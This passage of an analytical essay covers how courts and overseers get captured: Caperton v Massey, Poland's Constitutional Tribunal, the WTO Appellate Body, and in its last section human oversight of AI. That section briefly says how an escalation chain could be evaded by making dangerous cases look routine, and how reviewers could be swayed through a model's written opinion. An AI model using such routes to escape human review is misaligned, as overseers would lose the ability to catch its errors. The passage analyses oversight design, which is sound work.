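Corrupting the evidence can also be much cheaper than corrupting the judges. P&ID's two payments to Taiga's daughter around the time of the signing totaled roughly $12,500. Those payments alone didn't secure the award, but bribing two eminent arbitrators would surely have cost far more and carried a greater risk of exposure.

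Nigeria did better in a later arbitration, where it had its own evidence. Sunrise Power, which claimed $2.35 billion over the Mambilla hydropower project, faced open allegations that its promoter had bribed officials. allAfrica's *How Leno Adesanya's Sunrise Ltd Framed Alleged Bribe Payments to Govt Officials* (2026) reports that the company tried to present the payments as a reflection of Nigerian culture. Some of Nigeria's evidence came from a newspaper investigation based on the Pandora Papers, a leak of offshore financial records, according to allAfrica's *How Premium Times Investigation Helped Nigeria Defeat Leno Adesanya At Paris Tribunal* (2026).

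The arbitrators dismissed Sunrise's claims in September 2026 and ordered the company and its promoter to repay 75 percent of Nigeria's legal costs, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Wins $2.35bn Arbitration Battle With Sunrise Power* (2026). These reports don't establish how much the corruption evidence affected the result. But the Mambilla arbitrators could weigh it before they ruled, whereas the P&ID arbitrators did not know about the bribes.

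## Caperton v Massey: paying for a seat on the highest court

P&ID won its award by deceiving arbitrators it had not corrupted. Where voters elect judges, a party can instead spend money to influence who wins, and much of this spending is legal. In 2004 the head of a coal company spent about $3 million to help a lawyer win a seat on West Virginia's highest court. His company was about to ask that court to overturn a $50 million verdict against it.

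### The verdict, the election and the first two rulings

Hugh Caperton went bankrupt after A.T. Massey Coal canceled a contract with him. In August 2002 a West Virginia jury found Massey liable for fraud and for interfering with his contracts, and awarded him and his companies $50 million. The trial court upheld the verdict in June 2004, finding that Massey had ruined Caperton's businesses after calculating that it would profit.

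Massey's appeal would go to the state's Supreme Court of Appeals, which has five justices. One of them, Justice McGraw, was up for reelection that year, and Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, backed his challenger, Brent Benjamin. According to the opinions in Justia's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), Blankenship gave Benjamin's campaign the legal maximum of $1,000. He also gave almost $2.5 million to And For The Sake Of The Kids, a political group that opposed McGraw, and spent just over $500,000 on advertising and mailings of his own. His total was three times what Benjamin's campaign committee spent. Benjamin won by 53.3 percent to 46.7.

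In 2005 Caperton asked Benjamin to step aside from the case. Benjamin refused because he saw no objective evidence that he was biased. In November 2007 the court voted three to two to throw out the verdict, with Benjamin in the majority. The majority agreed that Massey's conduct warranted such a verdict, but held that a supply contract required Caperton to sue in Virginia and that an earlier Virginia judgment barred his claim anyway.

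Caperton asked for a rehearing. By then photographs had surfaced of Justice Maynard, who had voted for Massey, on the French Riviera with Blankenship. Maynard stepped aside, as did Justice Starcher, who had voted for Caperton and had publicly criticized Blankenship's election spending. Benjamin again refused to step aside and, as acting chief justice, chose the two replacements. Caperton then submitted a poll in which more than 67 percent of West Virginians doubted that Benjamin would be fair. Benjamin called the poll unreliable and refused a third time. In April 2008 Massey won again, 3–2. Benjamin voted with the majority, and the two judges he had chosen voted on opposite sides.

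### The majority's test and Roberts's 40 questions

West Virginia's highest court makes the final decision on questions of state law, but Caperton could still argue that Benjamin's participation violated the US Constitution's guarantee of due process. In June 2009 the US Supreme Court agreed with him, by five votes to four. Earlier rulings already required judges to step aside if they had a direct financial interest in the outcome. That rule would exclude the UMA voters who bet on the questions they decide. The new question was whether help in winning an election could also disqualify a judge.

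Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the majority, did not find that Benjamin was biased or that he had made a deal with Blankenship. He asked whether the circumstances would tempt an average judge. Under his test, there is a serious risk of bias when three conditions hold:

- Someone has a personal stake in a particular case.
- That person had "a significant and disproportionate influence" in putting the judge on the case, by raising money for the judge's election or directing the campaign.
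- The case was pending or imminent at the time.

A court judges the influence by comparing the support with the totals raised by the campaign and spent in the election, and by considering its apparent effect on the result. The objecting party doesn't have to prove that the money decided the election. No one has to establish why the judge voted as he did either. Capture is usually so hard to prove because it requires establishing that motive. Kennedy pointed out that a judge can examine his own motives and still misread them.

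Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting, argued that courts could not apply this test consistently, and listed 40 questions it left open. They included how much money is too much, whether the risk fades with time after the election, and whether a judge must also step aside if a party spent heavily to defeat him. Roberts expected every future litigant to claim that their case was the most extreme yet. He recalled that in 1989 the Court had announced another rule meant only for rare cases and had abandoned it eight years later as unworkable.

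Roberts also doubted that Blankenship's money had elected Benjamin, who won by seven points and had the support of all but one of the state's major newspapers. McGraw had given a damaging speech during the campaign. He also had help from a group that received large contributions from plaintiffs' lawyers and spent about $2 million on the race.

Roberts was right that the test is vague, but a precise limit would be easier to game. *Recusal as Remedy* (Edelstein and Benesh, 2024) quotes a model rule from the American Bar Association under which judges step aside once a party's contributions exceed an amount set by the state. A party could stay just below the limit. It could also give more than the limit to a judge it disliked and then demand that she step aside, unless only its opponent could object. A limit that counted only direct gifts would have missed almost all of Blankenship's money.

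### Massey wins without Benjamin

When the case returned to West Virginia, Benjamin did not take part. Massey won by four votes to one in November 2009. The majority consisted of Justices Davis, Ketchum and McHugh and James Holliday, a senior judge who sat in Benjamin's place, according to West Virginia Record. The ruling again relied on the contract clause that sent disputes to Virginia, Legal Newsline reports. Caperton had argued that enforcing the clause was unfair because the deadline for suing in Virginia had passed. Workman (2009), dissenting in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Company*, called the majority's approach "result-driven" and objected that the majority had created eight new points of law and applied them retroactively.

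Critics of the US Supreme Court's decision, such as Smith (2009) in *Caperton goes down for the count*, could now point out that Massey had won three times, the last time without Benjamin. This is good evidence that a judge with no debt to Blankenship could side with Massey. Of the ten other judges who voted in at least one of the three rulings, six favored Massey and four favored Caperton.

But the third ruling doesn't show that Massey would have won in 2007 without Blankenship's money. Davis was the only judge who took part all three times, so the 2009 court was almost entirely new. In both earlier rulings the other four judges had split evenly, and Benjamin's vote decided the case. He may have sincerely believed that Massey was right. We can't tell from the votes whether the money changed the result, because nobody knows whether McGraw would have won reelection without Blankenship's spending,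 or how he would then have voted.

### What the seat was worth

Blankenship's $3 million was 6 percent of the $50 million verdict, so the spending would have broken even if it raised Massey's chance of winning the appeal by 6 percentage points. By the time the state court first heard the appeal, interest had raised the potential bill to $76 million, according to the West Virginia Record.

To affect the case, the money had to change who won the election, and the new justice's vote then had to change the ruling. Suppose each of the other four judges independently had a 60 percent chance of siding with Massey, which is roughly what the later votes suggest.

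| Who holds the fifth seat | Chance that Massey wins |
|---|---|
| A justice certain to vote for Massey | 82% |
| A justice like the other four | 68% |
| A justice certain to vote for Caperton | 48% |

Replacing a justice certain to vote against Massey with one certain to vote for it would raise Massey's chance of winning the case by about 35 points, which is worth $17 million. The spending would have been a good bet if it raised the challenger's chance of winning the election by more than 17 points. If McGraw was no more hostile to Massey than the other justices, replacing him would be worth only $7 million, and the spending would have had to raise the challenger's chance by 43 points.

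These figures treat Massey's gain as Blankenship's own. He spent his personal wealth, but the company owed the $50 million, so he would have recovered only part of the saving through his stake in Massey. But a justice hears many cases, and a large coal company could expect to be in several of them. Roberts thought Blankenship's heavy spending in earlier West Virginia elections made it less likely that he was trying to influence this particular case. It could also mean that he valued a friendly court for future cases as well as this one.

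### Do donors change votes or back judges who already agree?

*The Partisan Price of Justice* (Kang and Shepherd, 2011) examined every state supreme court case over four years. Elected judges who had received more money from business groups were more likely to vote for businesses, though the link was statistically significant only for judges chosen in partisan elections. The money may have influenced the judges, or business groups may have backed judges who already favored them.

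To separate these explanations, *Free to Judge Revisited* (Kang and Shepherd, 2026) followed 31 elected justices in eight states who reached the mandatory retirement age. It compared each justice's votes in the final term, when reelection was impossible, with the same justice's votes in the term before. The data covered almost 6,900 business cases.

The average justice had received 30.7 percent of campaign money from business. A 10-percentage-point increase in that share was associated with a 5.4-point increase in the chance of a vote for the business side when the justice could still run again, and a 4.6-point increase in the final term. The link was about 15 percent weaker once justices no longer needed donors. In a 2023 book that compared retiring justices with other justices, Kang and Shepherd had found that the link was weaker by half to two-thirds among the retiring justices. They present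 the new result as confirmation. It points in the same direction, but it suggests that reelection pressure has a much smaller effect than the book implied.

Kang and Shepherd attribute the link that remains in the final term to donors' skill at choosing judges who agree with them. Gratitude could also explain some of it, since a justice can still feel indebted in her last term to a donor who helped her win her seat. Caperton feared such gratitude from Benjamin, and a study of retiring justices can't rule it out.

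In *Does Public Financing Affect Judicial Behavior?*, Hazelton, Montgomery and Nyhan (2021) studied a North Carolina reform that let candidates for the state supreme court campaign with public money. They compared the votes of two justices who took public money with those of four who did not, before and after the reform. They estimate that, relative to the other four, the two became about 60 percentage points less likely to vote for the side whose lawyer had donated to them.

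This estimate is fragile, partly because the sample contained only 43 cases in which a justice had received a donation from a lawyer involved. Before the reform, the four comparison justices had tended to vote against their donors, siding with the plaintiff every time a defendant's lawyer had donated but only 43 percent of the time when a plaintiff's lawyer had. Donations are unlikely to have caused this pattern, so it was probably chance, and part of the 60-point estimate comes from the pattern disappearing after the reform.

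The clearest evidence that donations change what judges do comes from lower courts. Yáñez and Sukhatme (2023), in *Judges for Sale*, studied Texas trial judges, who assign paid lawyers to poor defendants. Lawyers who donated to a judge's campaign received twice as many cases as non-donors in the month of the donation. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from the donation itself, and the rest from existing ties or shared views. In cases that ended that month, defendants with donor lawyers were also more likely to go to prison. But assigning paid work is different from deciding an appeal, where judges must give public reasons and persuade colleagues.

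Even if donations never changed a judge's vote, donors could still change rulings by helping sympathetic candidates win. Choudhary (2024), in *Judicial Selection and Production Efficiency*, found that after the US Supreme Court struck down bans on corporate election spending in 2010, average spending by candidates for state supreme courts rose by 33 percent, or about $200,000, and the courts gained more business-friendly judges. Researchers who want to know whether money corrupts judges have to separate this effect from judges' bias toward their donors, but a company that wants favorable rulings can benefit from either.

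### Wisconsin in 2025 and 2026

Blankenship's $3 million would be a modest sum in today's most expensive judicial elections. Wisconsin Watch (2025) puts spending on one Wisconsin Supreme Court seat in 2025 at $144.5 million, more than the $100.8 million spent on 68 state high court contests nationwide in 2021 and 2022. The news service WisPolitics counted about $115 million. Both figures are more than double the previous record of $51 million, set in the 2023 race for another Wisconsin seat (Bauer, 2025). The state limits direct gifts to a candidate to $20,000, but according to WPR, donors can give unlimited amounts through political parties and committees.

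Elon Musk and groups affiliated with him spent at least $21 million on the race, seven times what Blankenship had spent (Riccardi and Beaumont, 2025). Musk's candidate, Brad Schimel, lost to Susan Crawford by about 10 points. Musk supplied only about 15 percent of the total spending by Wisconsin Watch's count, and billionaires also helped fund Crawford's side, whereas Blankenship had outspent all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. A donor's share of the spending may therefore matter more than the amount.

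Spending fell sharply in 2026. A week before the April election, WisPolitics had tracked nearly $8.9 million in spending. Chris Taylor and her backers had outspent her conservative rival, Maria Lazar, by almost nine to one. Taylor won by about 20 points, giving the court's liberals a 5–2 majority (Pirlot 2026, *Victory margins in Wisconsin Supreme Court elections in the past decade*).

Spending probably fell because the 2023 and 2025 elections decided which side would control the court, while in 2026 the liberals already had a majority and would have kept it even if Taylor had lost. Donors seem willing to pay far more for the fourth vote on a seven-member court, which secures a majority, than for the fifth. On WisPolitics' figures, the 2025 race attracted about 13 times as much money as the 2026 race, although the 2026 count leaves out the final week.

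### Who decides whether a top judge must step aside

If a trial judge wrongly refuses to step aside, a higher court can correct her. On the highest court, the challenged judge often makes the final decision about stepping aside, as Benjamin did under West Virginia law. Kennedy noted that this left the judge accused of bias as the only person who could find the facts. Caperton got an outside review only because he could raise a question under the US Constitution. US Supreme Court justices also decide for themselves whether to step aside, and no court can review their decisions.

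Letting colleagues decide creates a different risk. In the coding example, a developer who had bribed two of the three engineers could challenge the third and have them remove her. An outside reviewer would prevent this but would have the final say on who judges, so the developer would have reason to influence the reviewer instead.

Someone also has to choose the replacement when a judge steps aside. Benjamin picked two of the five judges for the 2008 rehearing while Caperton was challenging his own right to sit. The two voted on opposite sides, so nothing suggests that he stacked the court, but choosing them at random would have avoided the suspicion.

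A party can also use recusal to remove a judge it dislikes. Starcher's criticism of Blankenship's spending gave Massey grounds to seek to remove a justice who had voted against it. If criticizing a party is enough to disqualify a judge, a party can gain by provoking the criticism. Kennedy cited earlier rulings that not every attack on a judge disqualifies him. Those rulings limit the tactic when the party insults the judge, but in Starcher's case the judge had criticized the party.

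Recusal rules might also discourage donors from spending. In Wisconsin, Ohio and Nevada, contributions alone cannot require a judge to step aside. Edelstein and Benesh compared these states with 19 others, using 219 state supreme court races from 2010 to 2020. After controlling for features of the race and the state, they found that candidates raised 75 percent less than in those three states where the rules didn't mention contributions, and 68 percent less where the rules listed them as a possible reason for recusal.

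Strict rules therefore did no better than having no rule, and the result depends heavily on Wisconsin, Ohio and Nevada. Only one state in the study changed its rule during those years, so something else about those three states could explain their expensive races. The best evidence that the rules had an effect is that the link was strongest for lawyers, who are likely to appear before the judges they support. Ideological groups gave just as much whatever the rule, presumably because they wanted judges who shared their views rather than a win in a particular case.

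## Poland's Constitutional Tribunal and the WTO Appellate Body: packing and emptying the bench

Blankenship's money helped replace one justice, and he needed voters to do it. A government that can appoint judges itself may be able to take over a whole court. After 2015, Poland's governing party did this to the Constitutional Tribunal, which decides whether the country's laws comply with its constitution. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), the United States blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, the highest court for trade disputes, until nobody was left to hear a case.

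### Judges for seats that were already filled

The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, elects the tribunal's 15 judges for nine-year terms. The takeover of the tribunal followed a smaller abuse by the previous centrist majority, which elected five new judges in October 2015, weeks before it lost an election. Three were for seats that fell vacant before the new parliament met, but the other two were for seats that would not fall vacant until December. The tribunal later ruled that the old parliament had no right to fill those two.

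Law and Justice (PiS), the national-conservative party that won the election, then took control in five steps:

1. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, refused to swear in the judges elected in October, including the three whose election was lawful, as Irish Legal News' *Irregularities in appointment of Polish judges* recounts.
2. In December the new Sejm elected five judges of its own, three of them to seats that the October judges had lawfully won. Duda swore in all five.
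3. The tribunal ruled on December 3 and 9 that the election of those three was unconstitutional. They went on to sit as judges anyway, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), and the three elected in October never took up their seats.
4. Parliament changed the tribunal's procedure. A full bench would now need at least 13 judges and a two-thirds majority, and the tribunal would have to hear cases in the order they arrived, which put any challenge to the new law at the back of the queue. The tribunal struck the law down in March 2016 without following the new procedure, and the government refused to publish the ruling.
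5. In December 2016 Duda appointed Julia Przyłębska as the tribunal's president. The judges were supposed to nominate candidates, but eight of the 14 present refused to vote because a colleague was missing. At most six of the 15 therefore took part.

The fourth step shows how a quorum rule can put pressure on a court. The new law required 13 judges for a full bench, and the tribunal had only 12 without the three disputed ones. It had to accept an unlawfully chosen judge, stop hearing major cases or defy the new law.

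### Who decides which judges hear a case

A government may not need a majority of the judges if it controls the person who assigns the cases. The tribunal's president chooses the judges for each case, and many cases go to panels of three or five. If five of the 15 judges always sided with the government, a randomly drawn panel of five would have a loyal majority 17 percent of the time. With seven loyal judges, the chance would be 43 percent. A president who can pick the panel freely needs only three loyal judges to give the government a majority on every panel of five, and PiS had elected three judges to seats that were already filled.

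In December 2026, eight judges elected under the next government adopted a resolution on case assignment, though their own right to run the tribunal is in dispute. Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026) reports their claim that panel selection had broken the statutory rules in a large share of cases. The judges have an obvious interest in saying so, but if they are right, the rules gave little protection because the person who broke them ran the only court that could have objected.

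Under the resolution, the president will assign judges in alphabetical order, taking account of the type and number of cases and the order in which they arrived. The president can depart from the alphabet in choosing the rapporteur, the judge who prepares the case, but must give specific reasons. This is better than letting the president choose freely, but a random draw would be harder to game, because a party that can work out whose turn comes next could time its filing to get a friendly panel.

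The Tribunal's president can also help one side by deciding which cases move forward. In naTemat's *Porażający bilans TK pod wodzą Święczkowskiego. Korwin-Piotrowska ujawnia, co robił*, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, who leads the eight, accuses Bogdan Święczkowski, Przyłębska's successor, of giving only four judgments as rapporteur in 2026, all on requests from the president of Poland or from the judge-nominating body that PiS had shaped. This evidence is weak because it comes from his rival and leaves out cases in which another judge was rapporteur.

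### The rulings, and what the European courts held

In October 2020 the tribunal ended legal abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, a change that many PiS politicians wanted but parliament had not passed. Several later rulings protected the government's changes to the courts, and the tribunal itself, from review by judges outside Poland.

In one of these disputes, wild boar and deer damaged turf grown by the company Xero Flor, which sued the state in 2012. Polish courts awarded it 60 percent of what it had asked for. It then complained to the Constitutional Tribunal, where a panel that included one of the three disputed judges ended the case.

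In May 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Poland had violated the company's right to a fair hearing and its right to "a tribunal established by law" (summarized in the court's *Election to Constitutional Court irregular, rendering bench unlawful*, 2021). The second violation depended on how the judge had got his seat, so the court didn't need to decide whether he was biased or whether the company deserved more money. Caperton's case likewise didn't require proof of a judge's motives.

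Przyłębska dismissed the ruling as "a gross violation of the law" that would have no effect in Poland, according to The Star's *European rights ruling opens way for challenges to Poland's top court* (2021). The prosecutor general, who was also the justice minister, asked the tribunal to review the article of the European human rights convention on which Xero Flor had relied. That November the tribunal sided with Przyłębska and found the article partly incompatible with the Polish constitution, in effect deciding whether anyone else could question its membership.

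Two other rulings in 2021 rejected the authority of the EU's Court of Justice. In July the tribunal refused to recognize that court's interim orders about how Poland organized its courts, and in October it denied that Polish courts could review whether judges had been lawfully appointed. The European Commission sued, and on December 18, 2025 the Court of Justice ruled against Poland on every point. It held that the tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because of how the three judges and Przyłębska had obtained their posts.

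This ruling came nine years after Przyłębska's appointment, when she had already left. Poland must comply, and the Commission can ask for financial penalties if it doesn't. But the EU court can't remove a Polish judge or swear one in, so Poland still has to make those changes itself.

### Why a captured court is hard to repair lawfully

A coalition led by Donald Tusk replaced the PiS government in December 2023, and parliament passed two laws to reform the tribunal in 2024. Poland's president can send a law to the tribunal before signing it, and Duda sent both. The judges whose positions were at stake could therefore rule on the laws.

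Only the tribunal itself could exclude the disputed judges from such a case, and its president chooses who hears a request to exclude them. A constitutional amendment would get around the tribunal, but it needs a two-thirds majority in the Sejm, which the coalition did not have.

For two years Tusk's government mostly ignored the tribunal's rulings. This limited the harm a captured court could do, but it also left Poland without a working check on its laws. A government that decides which rulings are legitimate can also ignore correct ones.

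Waiting for the judges' terms to end is the most clearly lawful remedy. With 15 seats and nine-year terms, five seats fall vacant every three years on average. A new parliamentary majority starting with no judges of its own would need almost five years to elect eight, longer than a parliamentary term. Tusk's coalition was luckier, because the terms of many judges elected under PiS ended at about the same time. During 2026 it elected eight judges, enough for a majority on the Tribunal.

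Duda's successor, Karol Nawrocki, who is aligned with PiS, then refused to swear in five of the eight new judges, citing their qualifications or the way parliament had chosen them. *The Oath “Towards” the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the judges as duly elected and the oath as a largely ceremonial act that completes their election. If this is right, Nawrocki, like Duda in 2015, used the ceremony to veto judges whom only the Sejm has the power to elect.

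### How far the repair had got by December 2026

The new judges also had trouble getting into the building. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court officials charged with preventing entry of new judges* (2026) reports that tribunal officials were charged in September with keeping them out. On October 30 the eight went in together. Korwin-Piotrowska suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and took charge as the longest-serving judge. Riot police kept the two suspended men and a crowd of protesters outside. Nawrocki and Święczkowski called it a coup d'état.

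Four days later the eight held a general assembly. Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026) explains that an assembly needs two-thirds of the judges, which normally means ten of 15. The other seven, all appointed under PiS, stayed away, and the eight decided they had enough. Eight is two-thirds of 12, so they met the requirement only if at least three of the 15 seats don't count. In late November the eight extended Święczkowski's suspension to 12 months, which he also rejects, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026).

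By early December, the eight controlled the building and had begun to organize the backlog, but the two sides disagreed about who led the tribunal and even about how many cases were waiting. Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171, while Święczkowski said that only 300 were really undecided and the rest were still going through preliminary checks. The split resembles a fork in a blockchain court, except that Poles can't each choose which version of the tribunal to obey.

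The effort to repair the tribunal could also end with the governing coalition capturing it in turn. In September the coalition elected a close associate of Tusk to the tribunal (Notes from Poland, *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge*, 2026). After Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have loosened the abortion law, Tusk said that the tribunal should take up the issue. In the newspaper column *To bardzo zła informacja dla obywateli*, Kataryna (2026) accuses the government of treating the tribunal as another stage of lawmaking, for cancelling the president's vetoes.

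The eight seem to have a much better claim to their seats than the three judges of 2015 had, because nobody else had already been elected to those seats. But all eight owe their seats to the same coalition. If the other seven never take part, assigning cases alphabetically will make little difference, because the coalition will have chosen every judge on every possible panel. A ruling against Tusk's government on something it cares about would be good evidence of independence.

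### How the Appellate Body lost its judges

Trade disputes between WTO members go first to a panel, and the losing side can appeal to the Appellate Body. A panel's ruling becomes binding when the members adopt it. Adoption is almost automatic because it fails only if every member, including the winner, objects. But members can't adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending.

The WTO's founders made it nearly impossible for one country to block a ruling. But they required every member to agree on appointments to the Appellate Body, so any country can block a new judge.

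The Appellate Body is supposed to have seven members, three of whom hear each case. *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body*, published by Japan's trade ministry (METI), describes how it emptied. Members' terms began to run out in June 2017, and the United States would not agree to replacements. By December 2019 only one member was left, too few to hear an appeal. That member's term ended in late 2020.

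A country that loses before a panel can still appeal to the empty Appellate Body, and the ruling then never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this "appealing into the void." According to the advocacy group Third World Network, the United States did this in early 2026 after a panel upheld China's complaint about clean-energy tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act.

Other countries have taken advantage of the blockade without supporting it. Indonesia appealed into the void after losing to the EU over Indonesia's restrictions on raw material exports. In EEAS's *EU Statements at the Dispute Settlement Body Meeting, 24 February 2026* (2026), the EU says it had offered Indonesia another way to appeal. But the EU has also appealed into the void, in a case that Russia brought over anti-dumping duties.

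At the end of 2022, appeals in 25 disputes were waiting to be heard, according to the WTO's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). By April 2025, countries had appealed 32 panel rulings to an Appellate Body with no judges, a WTO figure repeated in the encyclopedia article *Appellate Body*. The United States had brought two of those disputes and was the defendant in 11. The empty bench has therefore probably protected the United States more often than it has hurt it.

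Delay is valuable because WTO rulings generally apply only to the future, so a country that loses doesn't have to pay for the harm it has already done. Suppose an illegal tariff is worth $200 million a year to the country that imposes it. If a working Appellate Body takes a year to decide, a hopeless appeal is worth $200 million. If the appeal never ends, it is worth about $4 billion today at a discount rate of 5 percent. The winning side can reduce this gain by retaliating with tariffs, and in 2021 the EU changed its law to let it do so when an opponent appeals to the empty Appellate Body. Retaliation helps a small country much less, because its tariffs would barely affect a large one.

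### Why the United States blocks appointments

The United States argues that the Appellate Body exceeded its powers by creating rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) summarizes a meeting on November 24 at which Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the vacancies. The United States again refused. It cited 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019 and did not accept that the Appellate Body should operate fully while members were still discussing reform.

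The complaint has some merit. *Unappealable but not Unappealing*, from the trade and development think tank IISD, notes that the Appellate Body had ignored a provision in the anti-dumping agreement that calls for deference to national authorities. US administrations of both parties have kept up the blockade, which suggests that it isn't due only to one president's dislike of trade courts.

A country can sincerely object to a court and also benefit from closing it. By April 2026, according to Third World Network, the United States doubted that even a reformed system would be viable and was hinting that countries should settle disputes bilaterally. A country that wanted a more restrained Appellate Body would presumably say which reforms would persuade it to lift the block. Bilateral talks favor large economies because they can threaten and offer more.

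### A replacement for those who agree to it

In 2020 the EU and some other WTO members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members agree in advance to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators drawn from a standing pool of ten. WTO rules already allowed countries to settle disputes by arbitration, so the arrangement didn't need US consent. The arbitrators' award binds both sides without a vote of the WTO's members.

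Its first case concerned Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from the EU. IISD writes that the arbitrators largely followed the Appellate Body's earlier decisions but applied the deference rule that the Appellate Body had neglected. A substitute court can therefore correct some of the original's faults. Countries can also agree to arbitrate a single appeal without joining the arrangement, as the EU and Türkiye did in a dispute over medicines.

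The arrangement's weakness is that joining is voluntary. A country that expects to lose cases or wants to avoid binding rulings has good reason to stay out, and the United States and Indonesia have done so. The arrangement works best between countries that expect to win about as often as they lose, or that value a reliable system enough to accept some defeats.

Countries still file WTO complaints, and *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026) reports an increase despite the crisis. A panel ruling can still strengthen a government's position in negotiations, and some losing governments comply. China and Türkiye have repeatedly asked the WTO to postpone adopting a panel ruling, issued in July 2026, on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles while they look for a settlement. China may prefer a deal to a favorable ruling that Türkiye could block by appealing to the empty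 Appellate Body.

### Who gains from an empty seat

Packing a court produces rulings that favor whoever packed it, whereas emptying a court stops its rulings and favors whoever benefits while appeals are pending. Suppose the developer in the coding example vetoes every new engineer until the panel can't sit. If an approval stands until the panel overturns it, the developer keeps the $1,000 for each bad approval because the client's appeals are never heard. If an appeal suspends both the approval and the payment, the veto hurts the developer, because the client can avoid paying by appealing every approval.

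Emptying a court is usually easier than packing one. PiS needed a majority in parliament and a cooperative president to pack the Constitutional Tribunal, while the United States could empty the Appellate Body just by withholding its consent to appointments. It could also explain its reasons openly, because the rules gave it that power. The same would be true of anyone who could block appointments to an AI company's board.

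An empty court should also be easier to restore than a packed one. If the United States dropped its objection, the WTO could appoint seven new members and start on the backlog. Even after replacing its unlawfully elected judges, Poland would have to decide what to do with years of rulings by panels that included them. People have relied on some of those rulings, and canceling them all would harm parties who had nothing to do with the takeover.

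One way to remove the incentive to block appointments is to let the lower ruling become final if the top court can't hear an appeal within a set time. In October 2026 WTO members discussed making panel rulings final. A losing country could then no longer escape the ruling by appealing to an empty bench, but nobody could correct the mistakes of the three people on the panel.

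## Human boards and reviewers at the top of AI oversight

Poland's government and the United States gained power over top courts by controlling appointments. The people who oversee AI also depend on someone to appoint, pay and inform them, usually someone close to the AI company. When people rule on individual cases, they get much of their information from the AI models below them in the chain.

### How a case reaches a clinician

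Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built an escalation chain for healthcare modelled on the way nurses, physicians and specialists divide work in a hospital. AI agents play those roles in up to three tiers:

1. One agent picks the medical roles the case needs, and another assigns each role to a tier.
2. Each medical agent rates the risk from low to critical, gives its confidence in that rating and recommends whether the case should go up.
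3. One recommendation is enough to trigger an escalation, but agents in the tier above can refuse the case and send it back with comments.
4. A last agent reads all the opinions and writes the final assessment.

The agents can also call in a human clinician, but they decide when to do so, and an AI agent still writes the assessment. She therefore has less authority over the final decision than a senior doctor in a real hospital would.

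The system beat other methods on four of five safety tests. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0 percent on triage (deciding how urgently patients need care), against 57.1 percent for the next best method. Its lead on another test, 92.0 to 91.3, could easily be chance. Removing the lowest tier reduced safety the most. In a separate study, clinicians' feedback raised triage accuracy from 40 to 60 percent. The system had already scored 62 percent without that feedback, so the two results probably come from different cases or models.

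In the chain that Jung and colleagues built, a judge passes a case up when its confidence is low. Here, requests for human review often came with higher confidence. Agents that were more than 90 percent confident and still asked for a human had mostly rated the case as high or critical risk. An agent that is sure a patient is in danger should call a doctor. But agents that are confident a dangerous case is routine have little reason to call one, so a party that wanted to avoid human review would try to make its case look routine.

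Even an excellent clinician can't correct cases she never sees. Suppose each of three AI tiers forwards 90 percent of the dangerous cases it receives. About 73 percent then reach the clinician, and if she catches 95 percent of those, the system catches 69 percent overall. A clinician who never made mistakes would raise this only to 73 percent.

### How AI advice sways the person reviewing it

The cases that reach a person usually come with an AI's opinion. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists mammograms to classify, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct but only 46 percent of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 percent.

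Training people to use AI may not fix this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Half received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Their diagnoses scored 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for doctors whose advice had no planted errors. The trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from trusting bad advice.

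In the coding example, a developer that could influence the stronger model's written opinion might sway the three engineers without contacting them. The engineers could protect themselves by recording their own views before reading the model's, but this takes time and works only if they can judge the code unaided.

A company's directors face a similar problem, because they learn about the company mainly from the managers they are supposed to supervise.

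### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later moved its business into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. The directors chose their own successors, and investors had no vote. On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Altman and Brockman were the other two directors. The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave no details.

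Nobody could appeal the board's decision, but staff and investors could make it unworkable. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees had money at stake, since they had been about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion.

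Within five days the board had agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, joined a new board with Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

The episode shows that legal control wasn't enough, because the directors could dismiss Altman but couldn't make 700 people work for his replacement. It doesn't prove that the directors were right about him. The employees may have sincerely disagreed with them, and the board's silence gave them little reason to change their minds. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded that the old one had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

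They had also been poorly informed. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

### What OpenAI's safety committee can stop

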